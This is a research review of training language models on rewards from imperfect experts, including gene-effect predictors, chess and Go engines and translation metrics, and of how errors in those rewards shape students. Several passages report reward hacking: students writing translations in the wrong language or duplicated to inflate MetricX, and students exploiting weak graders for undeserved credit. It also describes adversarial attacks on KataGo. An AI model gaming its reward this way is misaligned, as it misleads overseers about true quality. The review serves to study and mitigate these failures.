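The score compares how often both genes are active with how often that would happen by chance. If each gene is active in 10% of cells, both would be active in 1% by chance. If both are actually active in 3%, the score is the natural log of 3, or about 1.1.

Some transfer is plausible, because genes that are active together often belong to the same process. But the score is the same whichever gene comes first, while silencing gene A can change gene B even if silencing B doesn't change A. Two genes can also be active together because a third controls both, so silencing one may leave the other unchanged. Co-expression can therefore help researchers choose which pairs to test, but it can't identify cause and effect.

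The student was also nearly guessing before training, so part of its improvement may come from practice at answering yes-or-no questions about genes. Training a second student on shuffled co-expression scores would show how much.

### Can simulation replace the experiments?

Istrate told VentureBeat in August 2025 that powerful cell models let researchers "simulate outcomes rather than testing them experimentally in the lab". She said that about 90% of work in biology is now experimental and 10% computational, and that her team wants to reverse those shares.

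The rbio1 results support the smaller claim that a predictor can turn existing measurements into a useful form. Its predictions about the fourth cell line came from experiments on the other three, so the student learned from laboratory data indirectly. A student trained directly on those three lines did about as well on F1. The predictor added no new measurements of the fourth line, and only laboratory results from that line could show whether its predictions were accurate.

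A predictive model still saves work if it lets a laboratory skip testing a new cell line with little loss of accuracy. Istrate and colleagues estimated that loss for student models trained on laboratory data. Leaving the tested line out of the training data lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points and F1 by about 5. That may be acceptable for choosing which experiments to run first, but hardly for deciding that an experiment is unnecessary.

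Laboratory results are not perfect either. Fawkes and colleagues split the cells from each experiment into two halves and used one half to predict the other. After a correction for the smaller samples, the correlation between the changes in gene activity in the two halves was between 0.63 and 0.81, depending on the cell line. A student model's predictions can't be expected to match the measurements much more closely than the two halves match each other.

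### Successors that went back to measured data

Three studies from 2026 use laboratory measurements rather than a model's predictions to reward the student model. None repeats the rbio1 comparison, but together they suggest that researchers still prefer measured data when they have enough of it.

Fawkes and colleagues gave a four-billion-parameter student model a list of genes related to the silenced gene, taken from biological databases. The student could add or remove genes. A program then averaged the measured effects of silencing the listed genes and used the average as its prediction. The student earned a reward for proposing valid changes and for bringing the prediction closer to the real measurement than the prediction from the original list.

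In the cell line K562, the original lists had a correlation of 0.597 with the measured changes. Halfway through training, the student's lists reached 0.617, which closed about a seventh of the gap to 0.737, the limit set by the experiment's reliability. A student trained without K562 reached 0.608, so what it had learned from other cell lines partly carried over.

The trained student also improved on PerturbQA's questions about whether a gene would change, although its training included no such questions. This makes the transfer reported for rbio1 more believable. But the method relies on averaging measured effects from the same cell line, so it can't make predictions for an entirely new one. Fawkes and colleagues present it as a proof of concept because reinforcement learning takes far more computation than rival methods.

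The second study, *PertMind* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), used the Tahoe-100M collection, which contains measurements from about 100 million drug-treated cells. Its student predicts whether a drug raises a gene's activity, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. The student receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, with further rewards for formatting and for predicting how related groups of genes respond. After training, it made better predictions for five cell lines that were not in its training data.

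This task is easier than it sounds, partly because the prompt may include the measured effect of the same drug on the same gene in another cell line, so the student can sometimes do well by copying it. Wu and colleagues also made the task easier by removing every unclear result, including all changes of moderate size, which a researcher couldn't do before knowing the outcomes.

The paper reports that the untrained model's samples already contained correct answers, and suggests that training concentrated abilities the model had. This is weak evidence, because with three possible answers, random guessing would include the right one in 96% of groups of eight samples.

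In *PertReason*, Kim, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give correct reasons along with correct predictions. They used databases of known interactions to find reference chains of genes that could connect each silenced gene or drug to the observed change. A model's reason passed if it formed a connected chain and included at least half of the reference links. Existing models often predicted the right outcome for the wrong reason, and a student model rewarded for both the answer and the links did so less often. But the reference chains are only plausible mechanisms, chosen partly because they fit the result, so a correct explanation could fail the test if the databases lack it.

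### Rewards without a laboratory or a predictor

*CellDuality*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, rewards the student for being consistent with itself. The student predicts how a cell will respond to a drug, then tries to work out the drug from that prediction. The closer it comes to the original drug, the higher the reward. On unfamiliar cases, this method did better than ordinary fine-tuning but not as well as rewarding the student with real outcomes. Consistency can't guarantee accuracy, because a student that always links a drug to the same wrong response can still recover the drug from that response.

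Owkin, a biotechnology company, gets exact rewards by simulating artificial gene networks. Its program changes one connection in a network and shows the student how gene activity shifts. The student has to identify the changed connection, and the correct answer is known because the program made the change. This could teach a student to reason about cause and effect without experimental noise, but it can't teach which connections exist in a human cell.

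Chemistry has both exact and approximate checks. A 2026 article, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Understanding Fundamental Principles of Catalysis*, describes rewarding a model only if its proposed reaction passes physical tests. Counting the atoms on both sides of a reaction is exact and takes almost no computation. Checking a proposed intermediate substance against a computed energy is less certain, because the computation relies on approximations. The article pairs these rewards with separate checks using specialised software, simulations and experiments.

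It is still unclear how good a soft verifier has to be. Outside biology, Cohere's *Soft-SVeRL* trained a language model to follow instructions, using another model to check each answer against a list of requirements. When the checker was a frozen copy of the student from before this training, the student essentially did not improve. Stronger checkers helped much more, but increasing the checker from 20 billion to 120 billion parameters added only 0.8 points. A similar experiment in biology would train identical students on scores from predictors of different accuracy and test them on the same laboratory results.

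## How far do the expert's own gaps limit the student?

An expert's gaps limit its student most when the errors are large and follow a pattern the student can learn. Small errors do little harm, and a student can average out errors that have no pattern, so it sometimes outperforms the expert. The chess network and the Go program that served as experts both have documented blind spots. None of the studies that trained language models on these experts' scores tested whether the students had acquired them.

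### Random error, bias and missing information

Random error in the expert's scores is unrelated to anything the student can recognise. For example, the expert might rate a move two points too high in one position and two points too low in a similar one. Systematic bias pushes the scores in the same direction whenever a certain feature is present, such as when the expert overrates every attack on the king.

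An expert's input can also omit a fact that the right answer depends on. Suppose a move usually wins 95% of the time but gives only a draw, worth 0.50, if it repeats the position for the third time. An expert that receives only the current board has to give the move the same score in both cases. If the repetition occurs in one case out of 100, the most accurate single score is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.50, or about 0.95. That score is far too high whenever the repetition occurs, and more training data would not correct it.

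A student can remove the expert's random errors only by generalising across positions. An expert network always returns the same score for the same position and move, so sampling more rollouts from one position repeats the error instead of averaging it out. In 1,000 similar positions where the same kind of move is best, the expert might prefer that move in 800 and err in 200 scattered ones. A student that can't tell the two groups apart will learn to play the move in all 1,000. If the expert instead errs in the 200 positions that have a bishop on a certain square, the student can learn the exception and copy the mistake, even though the expert's error rate is still 20%.

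Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive a formula for this effect. It covers simple students that fit a linear model to another model's numerical labels. Divide the labelling model's mean squared error into I, the part the student is able to reproduce, and F, the part it filters out. Let A be the error the student would make even after training on perfect labels. Then

labelling model's error = I + F

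student's error = I + A

The student does better exactly when F is greater than A. In one example, the labelling models have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reports a similar result for linear models. A student can filter out a teacher's random variation, but a structural deficiency in the teacher limits how well the student can do.

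Experiments with right-or-wrong graders also show that the pattern of errors matters. If a grader accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, at random, a right answer earns 0.5 more on average than a wrong one. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), right answers gradually displace wrong ones as long as this difference is positive, with the noise mainly slowing the process, but wrong answers take over if it is negative.

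Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained students on arithmetic tasks with a grader that made systematic errors. Consistently rejecting some right answers had much the same effect as random noise. Consistently accepting some wrong answers could make the student level off early or collapse, probably because the student was consistently rewarded for those answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors still lower final accuracy when the amount of training is fixed or a KL penalty limits how much the student can change.

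### How much can small errors cost?

Write Q(a) for the true value of an action and Q̂(a) for the expert's score. Suppose every score is within ε of the truth. Let a* be the best action and â the one with the highest score. The loss from choosing â is

Q(a*) − Q(â) = [Q(a*) − Q̂(a*)] + [Q̂(a*) − Q̂(â)] + [Q̂(â) − Q(â)]

Each of the outer brackets is at most ε. The middle bracket can't be positive, because no action scores higher than â. Choosing the top-scored action therefore loses at most 2ε.

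If each of the expert's scores is off by at most 0.05, the expert can rank two moves in the wrong order only when their true values differ by no more than 0.10, so a student that follows it loses at most 0.10. For example, the expert might score two moves at 0.65 and 0.67 when their true values are 0.70 and 0.62. The student would then play the second move and lose 0.08. If the second move were worth only 0.59, its score could not exceed 0.64, while the first move's score could not fall below 0.65, so the expert would rank them correctly.

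The bound applies to one decision. Over a game in which the student makes 40 moves, the losses could total up to 80ε, although the worst case is unlikely to occur on every move.

The bigger problem is that ε must bound the expert's error on every action the student might take. An expert could be accurate to within 0.02 on 999 out of 1,000 moves but score the remaining one, a move that loses at once, at 0.95. Its average error would still be about 0.02, but ε would be 0.95 and the bound would be 1.90, which is useless because no move can lose more than 1.

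Choosing the move with the highest score also makes such errors more likely to matter. If each of 30 legal moves has a one in 1,000 chance of being a losing move that the expert badly overrates, about 3% of positions contain at least one. Over 40 moves, the student has about a 70% chance of meeting at least one such position. If it finds the overrated move, that move looks like the best choice, and reinforcement learning can then make the student play it more often.

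### What do the chess and Go experts get wrong?

The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues can't detect draws by repetition. During play, a separate program checks whether the network's next move would cause one and, if so, replaces the move's score with 50%. This check doesn't help the network plan ahead, so an opponent may still be able to force a repetition.

The network can also delay a win when many moves lead to one. Stockfish scores a forced checkmate as a number of moves instead of an advantage in pawns, and Ruoss and colleagues converted all these scores to a winning chance of 100%. The training labels therefore don't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. In one game, a small version of the network could have forced mate in three moves but played a line that needed five. The network's input doesn't include its earlier moves, so it can switch from one winning plan to another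 without finishing either, and each extra move is another chance to make a mistake.

To reduce this problem, Ruoss and colleagues use Stockfish to choose among the top five moves when the network scores all of them above 99% and Stockfish also rates them as winning. Both fixes are outside the network, so a trainer who uses its raw scores as rewards would have to add them again. The near-ties are also a problem for GRPO, which can magnify tiny differences between the rewards for several winning moves.

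KataGo also sometimes fails to detect that a ring of its own stones around an enemy group is in danger of capture. This weakness is more surprising because amateurs can easily see the danger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) first reported it, using a program trained specifically to beat KataGo. The program won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 steps of search per move, and it could still win when KataGo used up to ten million. One of the researchers learned to win in the same way without a computer's help.

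Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to repair the weakness:

| Repair | Known attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adding examples of the weakness to KataGo's training | KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker | one attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, despite 65,536 steps of search per move |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | KataGo lost only a few percent of games | one attacker won 81% of games at 512 steps of search per move |
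| Building a Go program with a different type of neural network | the original attack still worked | further training of the attacker also succeeded |

The 81% result took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended version. Most of the new attacks still involved encircled groups, in shapes that people find no harder to handle. KataGo seems to have learned particular examples but not the general rule. More search and more defensive training made it harder to beat, and later versions may be stronger still, but the 2024 study found no complete fix.

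The research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five other strong Go programs with the same weakness, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes it. A program that only plays opponents like itself may never have to correct a mistake they all share.

### Do students inherit these gaps?

The experiments on chess and Go students don't show how far the expert's gaps limit the student. Hwang and colleagues tested their students on short puzzles, where draws by repetition rarely arise. Ma and colleagues tested LoGos on positions from human games, which presumably contain few encircled groups of the kind KataGo misjudges. The same is probably true of LoGos's training data, so KataGo's mistakes about these groups may have had little effect on the student's rewards.

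Even if LoGos did badly in such positions, that wouldn't prove it inherited the weakness from its expert, because language models have weaknesses of their own in Go, as the failures to recognise atari suggest. A convincing experiment would train two copies of the same student, one on the expert's original scores and one on corrected scores, and compare their mistakes. This would be easy to do with the chess network, because the correction for repetitions is a simple rule. Both students would need the record of the game's moves. If the one trained on the original scores allowed more draws by repetition from winning positions, the expert's gap would be the likely cause.

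*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) gives direct evidence that a student can inherit gaps from a grader that is another language model. The graders had a mild tendency to mark down certain kinds of correct answer. After training on their scores, the student consistently refused to give such answers, even when it had the relevant knowledge. Using a jury of several graders didn't remove the effect. A narrow expert such as a chess engine differs from a language model in many ways, but its scores are used as a reward in the same way, so it could well have the same effect.

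### Can a student surpass its expert?

One argument that a student can surpass its expert is that judging is easier than producing. A translation metric can't write translations, so a student trained on its scores will soon translate better than the metric could, though it won't necessarily judge translations any better. The argument is even weaker in chess, because an action-value network can play the move it scores highest. A student that perfectly maximises the network's score will only play as well as the network.

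The other arguments are that the student can average out the expert's random errors and that it already knows things the expert doesn't. The second of these depends heavily on the KL penalty. Return to the moves worth 0.70 and 0.62, which the expert scores in the wrong order, and suppose that before training the student plays the better move 60% of the time and the worse one 40%. The expert's score favours the worse move by 0.02. In the target policy, the ratio between the two probabilities changes by a factor of exp(0.02/β):

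| KL weight β | Factor in favour of the worse move | Better move in the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 0.01 | 7.4 | 17% |
| 0.001 | 485 million | almost 0% |

With a strong penalty, the student still favours the better move. With a penalty weight of 0.001, as in the chess experiment, the expert's small mistake completely overrides the student's prior knowledge. Some of that knowledge can survive if training is incomplete, but the objective does not preserve it at this weight.

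The main argument against expecting a student to surpass its expert is that, where the expert is wrong, the student gets a higher reward for matching the expert than for being right. The student can therefore improve on the expert only by failing to fit the expert's scores perfectly. Ruoss and colleagues likewise considered supervised training on Stockfish's scores unlikely to produce a network much stronger than Stockfish.

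#### Evidence from weak-to-strong generalisation

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI found that strong models often do outperform the weaker models that train them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned language models from the GPT-4 family on labels produced by much smaller ones. They measured the share of the performance gap that each student recovered:

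(student − weak model) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak model)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the strong model trained on true labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the other two.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but more than 40% when student and supervisor were closer in size. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

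Burns and colleagues also found that the student's accuracy depended on the kind of errors in its labels. When they replaced a weak model's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels, but it hardly improved on its labels when it could reproduce the weak model's errors exactly. Students also tended to improve early in training and then get worse as they learned the weak model's mistakes. On language tasks, stopping each student when it was most accurate would have raised the recovered share by 15 percentage points, but identifying when to stop required the true labels.

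These results are less encouraging for a chess student, because the strong models already knew much about the tasks from pre-training and the weak labels mainly drew out that knowledge. But Hwang and colleagues' students knew far less about chess than their expert did. A large general model trained by a small biology predictor would be closer to the setup in these results, but Istrate and colleagues didn't compare their students with the predictor that trained them.

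In experiments by Burns and colleagues, students learned by imitating a weak model's labels, and larger students copied fewer of its errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no such benefit from size when students of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters learned medical question answering by searching for answers that a weak grader scored highly. In all three, the rate of undeserved credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. A student that searches for high scores can find the grader's mistakes however much it knows.

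Later work on weak-to-strong training has tried to reduce the student's dependence on its supervisor. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) uses a weak model only to adjust the size of the student's updates, while a separate checker provides the reward. The weak model's ability no longer limits the student, but the checker's accuracy still does. C1, the chess student that outperformed the model that provided its explanations, is a similar case because Stockfish had supplied the correct moves.

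How the student learns also affects how far the expert's gaps limit it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested students on mathematics, science and graph problems with scarce data, noisy rewards or rewards based on the model's own outputs. Students whose training reward quickly reached its maximum tended to memorise answers, and their reasoning didn't support those answers. Such a student is unlikely to average out an expert's errors. The failing models could generalise only if they were first fine-tuned on worked reasoning.

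#### Chess networks trained beyond imitation

Training on game results is one way to move beyond the expert's opinion. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) took a Leela Chess Zero network that had learned to imitate a search program's choices and trained it for 2,000 steps on games against itself. Each move's reward depended on how the network's estimate of its winning chances changed, and the results of finished games anchored those estimates.

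The new training improved only slightly on the original imitation. Accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to about 94.9% in the best self-play versions, and the highest-rated version gained about 17 rating points. Some of that gain may be luck, since Miłosz and colleagues picked the best of many runs. Adding search to an earlier Leela network raised its rating by 566 points, from 2292 to 2858, in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament.

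Almost all the corrected mistakes were in positions where the original network had come close to choosing the right move. The table covers the 6,840 positions where the original network chose a wrong move, grouped by the probability it gave to the right one.

| Original probability of the right move | Positions | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | 0% |
| 5% to 15% | 1,345 | about 4% |
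| 15% to 30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | about 41% |

A longer run might correct some of the positions in the first row, but the results suggest that a student can surpass its expert only if it has an outside source of truth and explores enough to use it.

A student may well beat an expert whose errors are mostly random, especially if the student already knows the subject and training stops early. There is little reason to expect the student to overcome an expert's systematic gap by training on that expert's scores.

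### Why does a test need another source of truth?

A test graded by the same expert can't detect the expert's gaps. In the example with two moves, a student would get the top mark for playing the worse move and a lower mark for playing the better one. A student that always chose the move its expert scores highest would get a perfect score, however many mistakes the expert makes. KataGo-Bench-1K has this limitation when it is used to evaluate LoGos, because KataGo supplied both the training rewards and the accepted answers.

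A flawed grader can score a student much higher than an exact checker would. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained students on flawed graders and also scored their outputs with an exact checker, whose scores were not used in that training. One grader measured only how many of the required items an answer included, without penalising extra ones. After 150 training steps, the average score from this grader was 0.974, but the true score was 0.692, slightly below the student's starting score of 0.731. Training on the exact checker's scores instead raised the true score to 0.871.

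Asking several experts helps only if they make different mistakes. Li and Cai treat each expert's score as the truth plus an error. If the truth were 0.1 lower and every expert's error 0.1 higher, all the scores would be the same, so comparing the experts could not distinguish the two situations, even with unlimited examples. A second Go program may therefore agree with KataGo about an encircled group only because it has the same weakness. Some true answers are necessary, although the number depends more on how much the experts leave unresolved than on the size of the student.

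The true answers have to come from a source that doesn't share the suspected gap. For draws by repetition, a program that applies the rules to the full record of the game is enough. Checking gene predictions requires new laboratory measurements that weren't used to train the predictor. For Go, a person or program can play the position out to see whether the group survives, provided the opponent knows how to attack it.

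The test also has to contain the situations where the expert is likely to fail. If a gap affects one position in 1,000, a random test of 1,000 positions has a 37% chance of missing it. Even if it appears once, it changes the score by only 0.1 percentage points. Testers therefore need to choose suspicious positions or train an opponent to find them. Tseng and colleagues found that the repaired versions of KataGo passed the old tests but lost to new attackers, so a fixed set of known problems isn't enough.

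Good performance on data like the training data also doesn't reliably predict performance on other data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained strong models on weaker models' judgments of which answers people prefer. One student beat its weak supervisor by 0.33 percentage points on the dataset used for training, but did 2.61 points worse than the supervisor on another dataset about helpfulness. This happened even with a method designed to improve transfer.

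In chess, an independent test should include whole games as well as puzzles. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of their network directly on puzzle solutions, its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points. Some of the games should be against unrelated opponents, because networks that share a weakness won't exploit it when they play each other.

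## What happens when the score rises and quality does not?

Training on an expert's scores favours good answers, but it also favours answers that the expert overrates. The score can therefore keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. In machine translation, human raters have confirmed improvements, but less consistently than the metrics indicated. One student model trained on a single translation metric wrote 92% of its translations in the wrong language.

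### Selecting answers also selects errors

The simplest way to use a score is to sample n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the chosen answer has an average score of 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of this. On average, the chosen answer is 1.25 better than a typical one, and its score overstates its quality by 1.25. Choosing by true quality would have given an average improvement of 1.77.

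Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. For normally distributed errors, the share of the gain that is real is

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

If the errors had half the standard deviation of quality, the share would be 80%. In either case, quality keeps rising with n, though by less than the score. In the original example, picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a score of 4.58 and a real gain of 2.29.

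Selection also has a limited effect on the policy. Rank all the student's possible answers by score and let u run from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range, while the best of n falls at u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence between the two is

∫ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n−1)/n

Choosing the highest-scoring of n answers shifts the student's output distribution by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 nats for n = 16. The divergence equals this bound if no two answers have the same score. Selection also makes no answer more than n times as likely, so an answer the student gives once in a million attempts will be the best of 16 at most 16 times in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced.

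### When more selection makes answers worse

Suppose the expert also has a systematic flaw, and scores 1% of the student's answers at 8, higher than practically any ordinary answer, even though their quality is −3.

| Answers sampled | Average score | Average quality | Average quality without the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 3.3 | 0.62 | 1.25 |
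| 64 | 5.5 | −0.55 | 1.66 |

With four samples, the bad answers rarely appear, and selection mostly improves quality. With 64, about 47% of groups contain a bad answer, and the expert always scores it highest. The average score rises throughout, so a trainer who saw only the score could not tell when quality had peaked. The 2ε bound on the quality lost to small errors does not help here, because the expert's error on one kind of answer is very large.

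### How did quality change in measured training runs?

Gao and colleagues needed to know the true quality of far more answers than human raters could judge at reasonable cost, so they treated the scores of a reward model with six billion parameters as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the large model scored higher, and used these as imperfect experts. They then trained a student with 1.2 billion parameters to raise an imperfect expert's score, and used the large model to measure whether the student's answers had improved.

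They usually improved at first and then got worse. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the true score:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the later decline. Quality peaks where the derivative is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n selection and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n quality would peak at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which is roughly what picking the best of 150 answers gives. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

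Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the expert was trained on. For instance, an expert might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better and give high scores to answers that are far too long. Random error alone could not have caused the decline.

Quality declined more slowly with larger experts. A larger student started with better answers than a smaller one and gained less from training. The gap between its two scores was almost the same as the smaller student's, and its quality peaked at a similar KL divergence.

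The problem also occurs without reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in models trained on preference pairs, with quality judged by GPT-4. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, and correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

### How do translation metrics train a student?

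Machine translation is a good test case because researchers have trained translation models on learned metrics and then asked professional translators to judge the results. One such metric, COMET, uses a multilingual neural network to turn the source text, the translation and a human reference translation into lists of numbers, from which it predicts the rating people would give. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains that COMET is trained to minimise the squared difference between its predictions and past human ratings. MetricX works similarly but predicts an error score from 0 to 25.

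Some versions of both metrics need no reference, so they can score translations of any text, even in languages with few existing translations. Older metrics such as BLEU and chrF count the words or characters that a translation shares with a reference. They agree less well with human ratings, but they have different weaknesses because they don't learn from those ratings.

Developers also choose among learned metrics by testing how well they agree with people. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found that the standard test gives more weight to preserving meaning than to fluent writing. One version of MetricX ranked seventh or eighth in that test and third in a more balanced one. Developers who choose the winner of the standard test therefore get a metric with the same bias, and any student model trained on that metric may learn it too.

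A metric's scores can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, rank translations for preference pairs or select examples for supervised fine-tuning.

Google's translation team used both selection and reinforcement learning for TranslateGemma, a family of translation models. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 128 translations of each source text, and the team kept the ones MetricX scored best for the training data. The team also used MetricX to choose the source texts, preferring those where the score improved most between two trial translations. This probably finds texts where better translations are possible, but it may also favour texts on which MetricX makes large errors.

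### One metric and three corrections

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, show how badly reinforcement learning on a single metric can go. They used GRPO, with eight rollouts per sentence, to train LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, which translates between 101 languages. The reward was the MetricX score, computed without a reference translation. The table shows results for translations from seven test languages. spBLEU (a variant of BLEU) and xCOMET (a relative of COMET) run from 0 to 100, and any translation in the wrong language gets the lowest score in the xCOMET column.

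| Training reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and a language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX, a language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

MetricX receives the source and the translation, but not the name of the language the user asked for. It can therefore give a high score to a good Korean translation when the user wanted Chinese, or to an English sentence copied unchanged. A much smaller student, with half a billion parameters, learned to write every translation twice. MetricX can also accept a reference translation in the same input text, so it apparently treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference.

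The language check gave the lowest possible reward to any translation in the wrong language. This stopped the student from using the wrong language, but it now tended to add content that was not in the source. Its xCOMET score rose by five points while its spBLEU score fell below its starting value. A trainer who looked only at xCOMET would have considered this version the best.

The last correction matched words in the source with words in the translation and penalised omissions and additions. The average translation length fell to 65 tokens, close to the human references' 62. As Liu and colleagues gave this correction more weight, up to the level they finally chose, the student's spBLEU score on a separate set of sentences rose from 12.9 to 19.7 while its MetricX score got worse, and the version with the best MetricX score had the lowest spBLEU score.

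Human raters confirmed that the full reward helped. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model's translations in 42% of cases and the original model's in 24%. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. The remaining cases were ties.

Liu and colleagues also used the full reward to choose the best of 32 translations of each sentence, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the chosen translations. Averaged over all test directions, this raised spBLEU by 1.6 points and xCOMET by 2.3, while reinforcement learning raised them by 2.2 and 6.4. The extra gain from reinforcement learning was much larger on xCOMET, a learned metric, which may mean that xCOMET overstates it.

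### What did human raters find?

TranslateGemma's reward combined MetricX with four other measures, including a model that marks individual errors and a measure of overlap with reference translations. The largest version, with 27 billion parameters, reduced the average MetricX error from 4.04 to 3.09, and scores improved for all 55 language pairs tested. Professional translators then marked the errors in translations for ten pairs from another test. The table compares TranslateGemma with Gemma 3, the model it was trained from. Lower scores are better.

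| Language pair | Gemma 3 | TranslateGemma |
|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| English to Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| English to Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| English to Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| English to Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| English to Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| English to German | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Czech to German | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Japanese to English | 11.6 | 13.4 |

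Seven language pairs clearly improved, so most of the progress was real. For English to German, however, the MetricX error fell from 1.63 to 1.19 while the human score hardly changed. Translations from Japanese got worse because the model made more mistakes with names, although it made fewer errors of other kinds.

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that COMET, a learned metric, did not penalise wrong names and numbers enough in translations between English and German. TranslateGemma may have learned to neglect names because the metrics used to train it had a similar weakness. But its training also included supervised fine-tuning, and *TranslateGemma Technical Report* doesn't give human ratings for the model before reinforcement learning, so the cause is uncertain.

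### Do other metrics reveal the problem?

Researchers often grade a student model with a different metric from the one that trained it. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reported a gap between learned metrics and word-overlap metrics when a system selected its own output by score. Two later studies found that many alternative metrics share the same bias. Both studies isolated the metric's effect by selecting among finished translations instead of training a student.

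In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 English-to-Chinese translations of each text and used a metric to choose the one that agreed best with the others. They compared the chosen translation with the model's ordinary output, which takes the most probable token at each step. BLEURT is another learned metric, and COMETKiwi is a version of COMET that needs no reference.

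| Evaluation metric | Ordinary output | Chosen by COMET | Chosen by BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 | 87.06 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | 74.33 |
| COMETKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 | 81.65 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 |

Each metric's score improved most when that metric was used to select the translations. COMETKiwi and MetricX also improved in both cases, so either could seem to confirm that the translations were better, but chrF, which measures overlap with the reference, fell sharply. A good translation can use different words from the reference, so the fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse. But comparisons with human ratings showed the same distortion in COMET's scores. In the automatic comparison, most of the disagreement came from about a third of the translations, for which COMET rose while chrF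 fell.

The effect was weaker when Pombal and colleagues used metrics only to select training data. They trained a two-billion-parameter model on 80,000 examples chosen from 10 million. Selecting examples with COMETKiwi instead of at random improved scores on every metric, including chrF, which rose from 24.4 to 26.6. Each metric still tended to give higher scores to the model trained on the data it had selected, which made it hard to tell which selection was best.

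Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used MetricX to choose among 128 translations. This reduced the average error score that MetricX assigned from 1.58 to 0.66 across 14 language pairs. But when human raters marked errors in 400 passages for each of six pairs, they found that translations selected by a single metric were no better than ordinary output. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that single-metric selection favoured fluent but inaccurate translations. Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations selected this way, so the method may help in some settings, but the size of the gain in the metric's score is a poor guide to how much quality improves.

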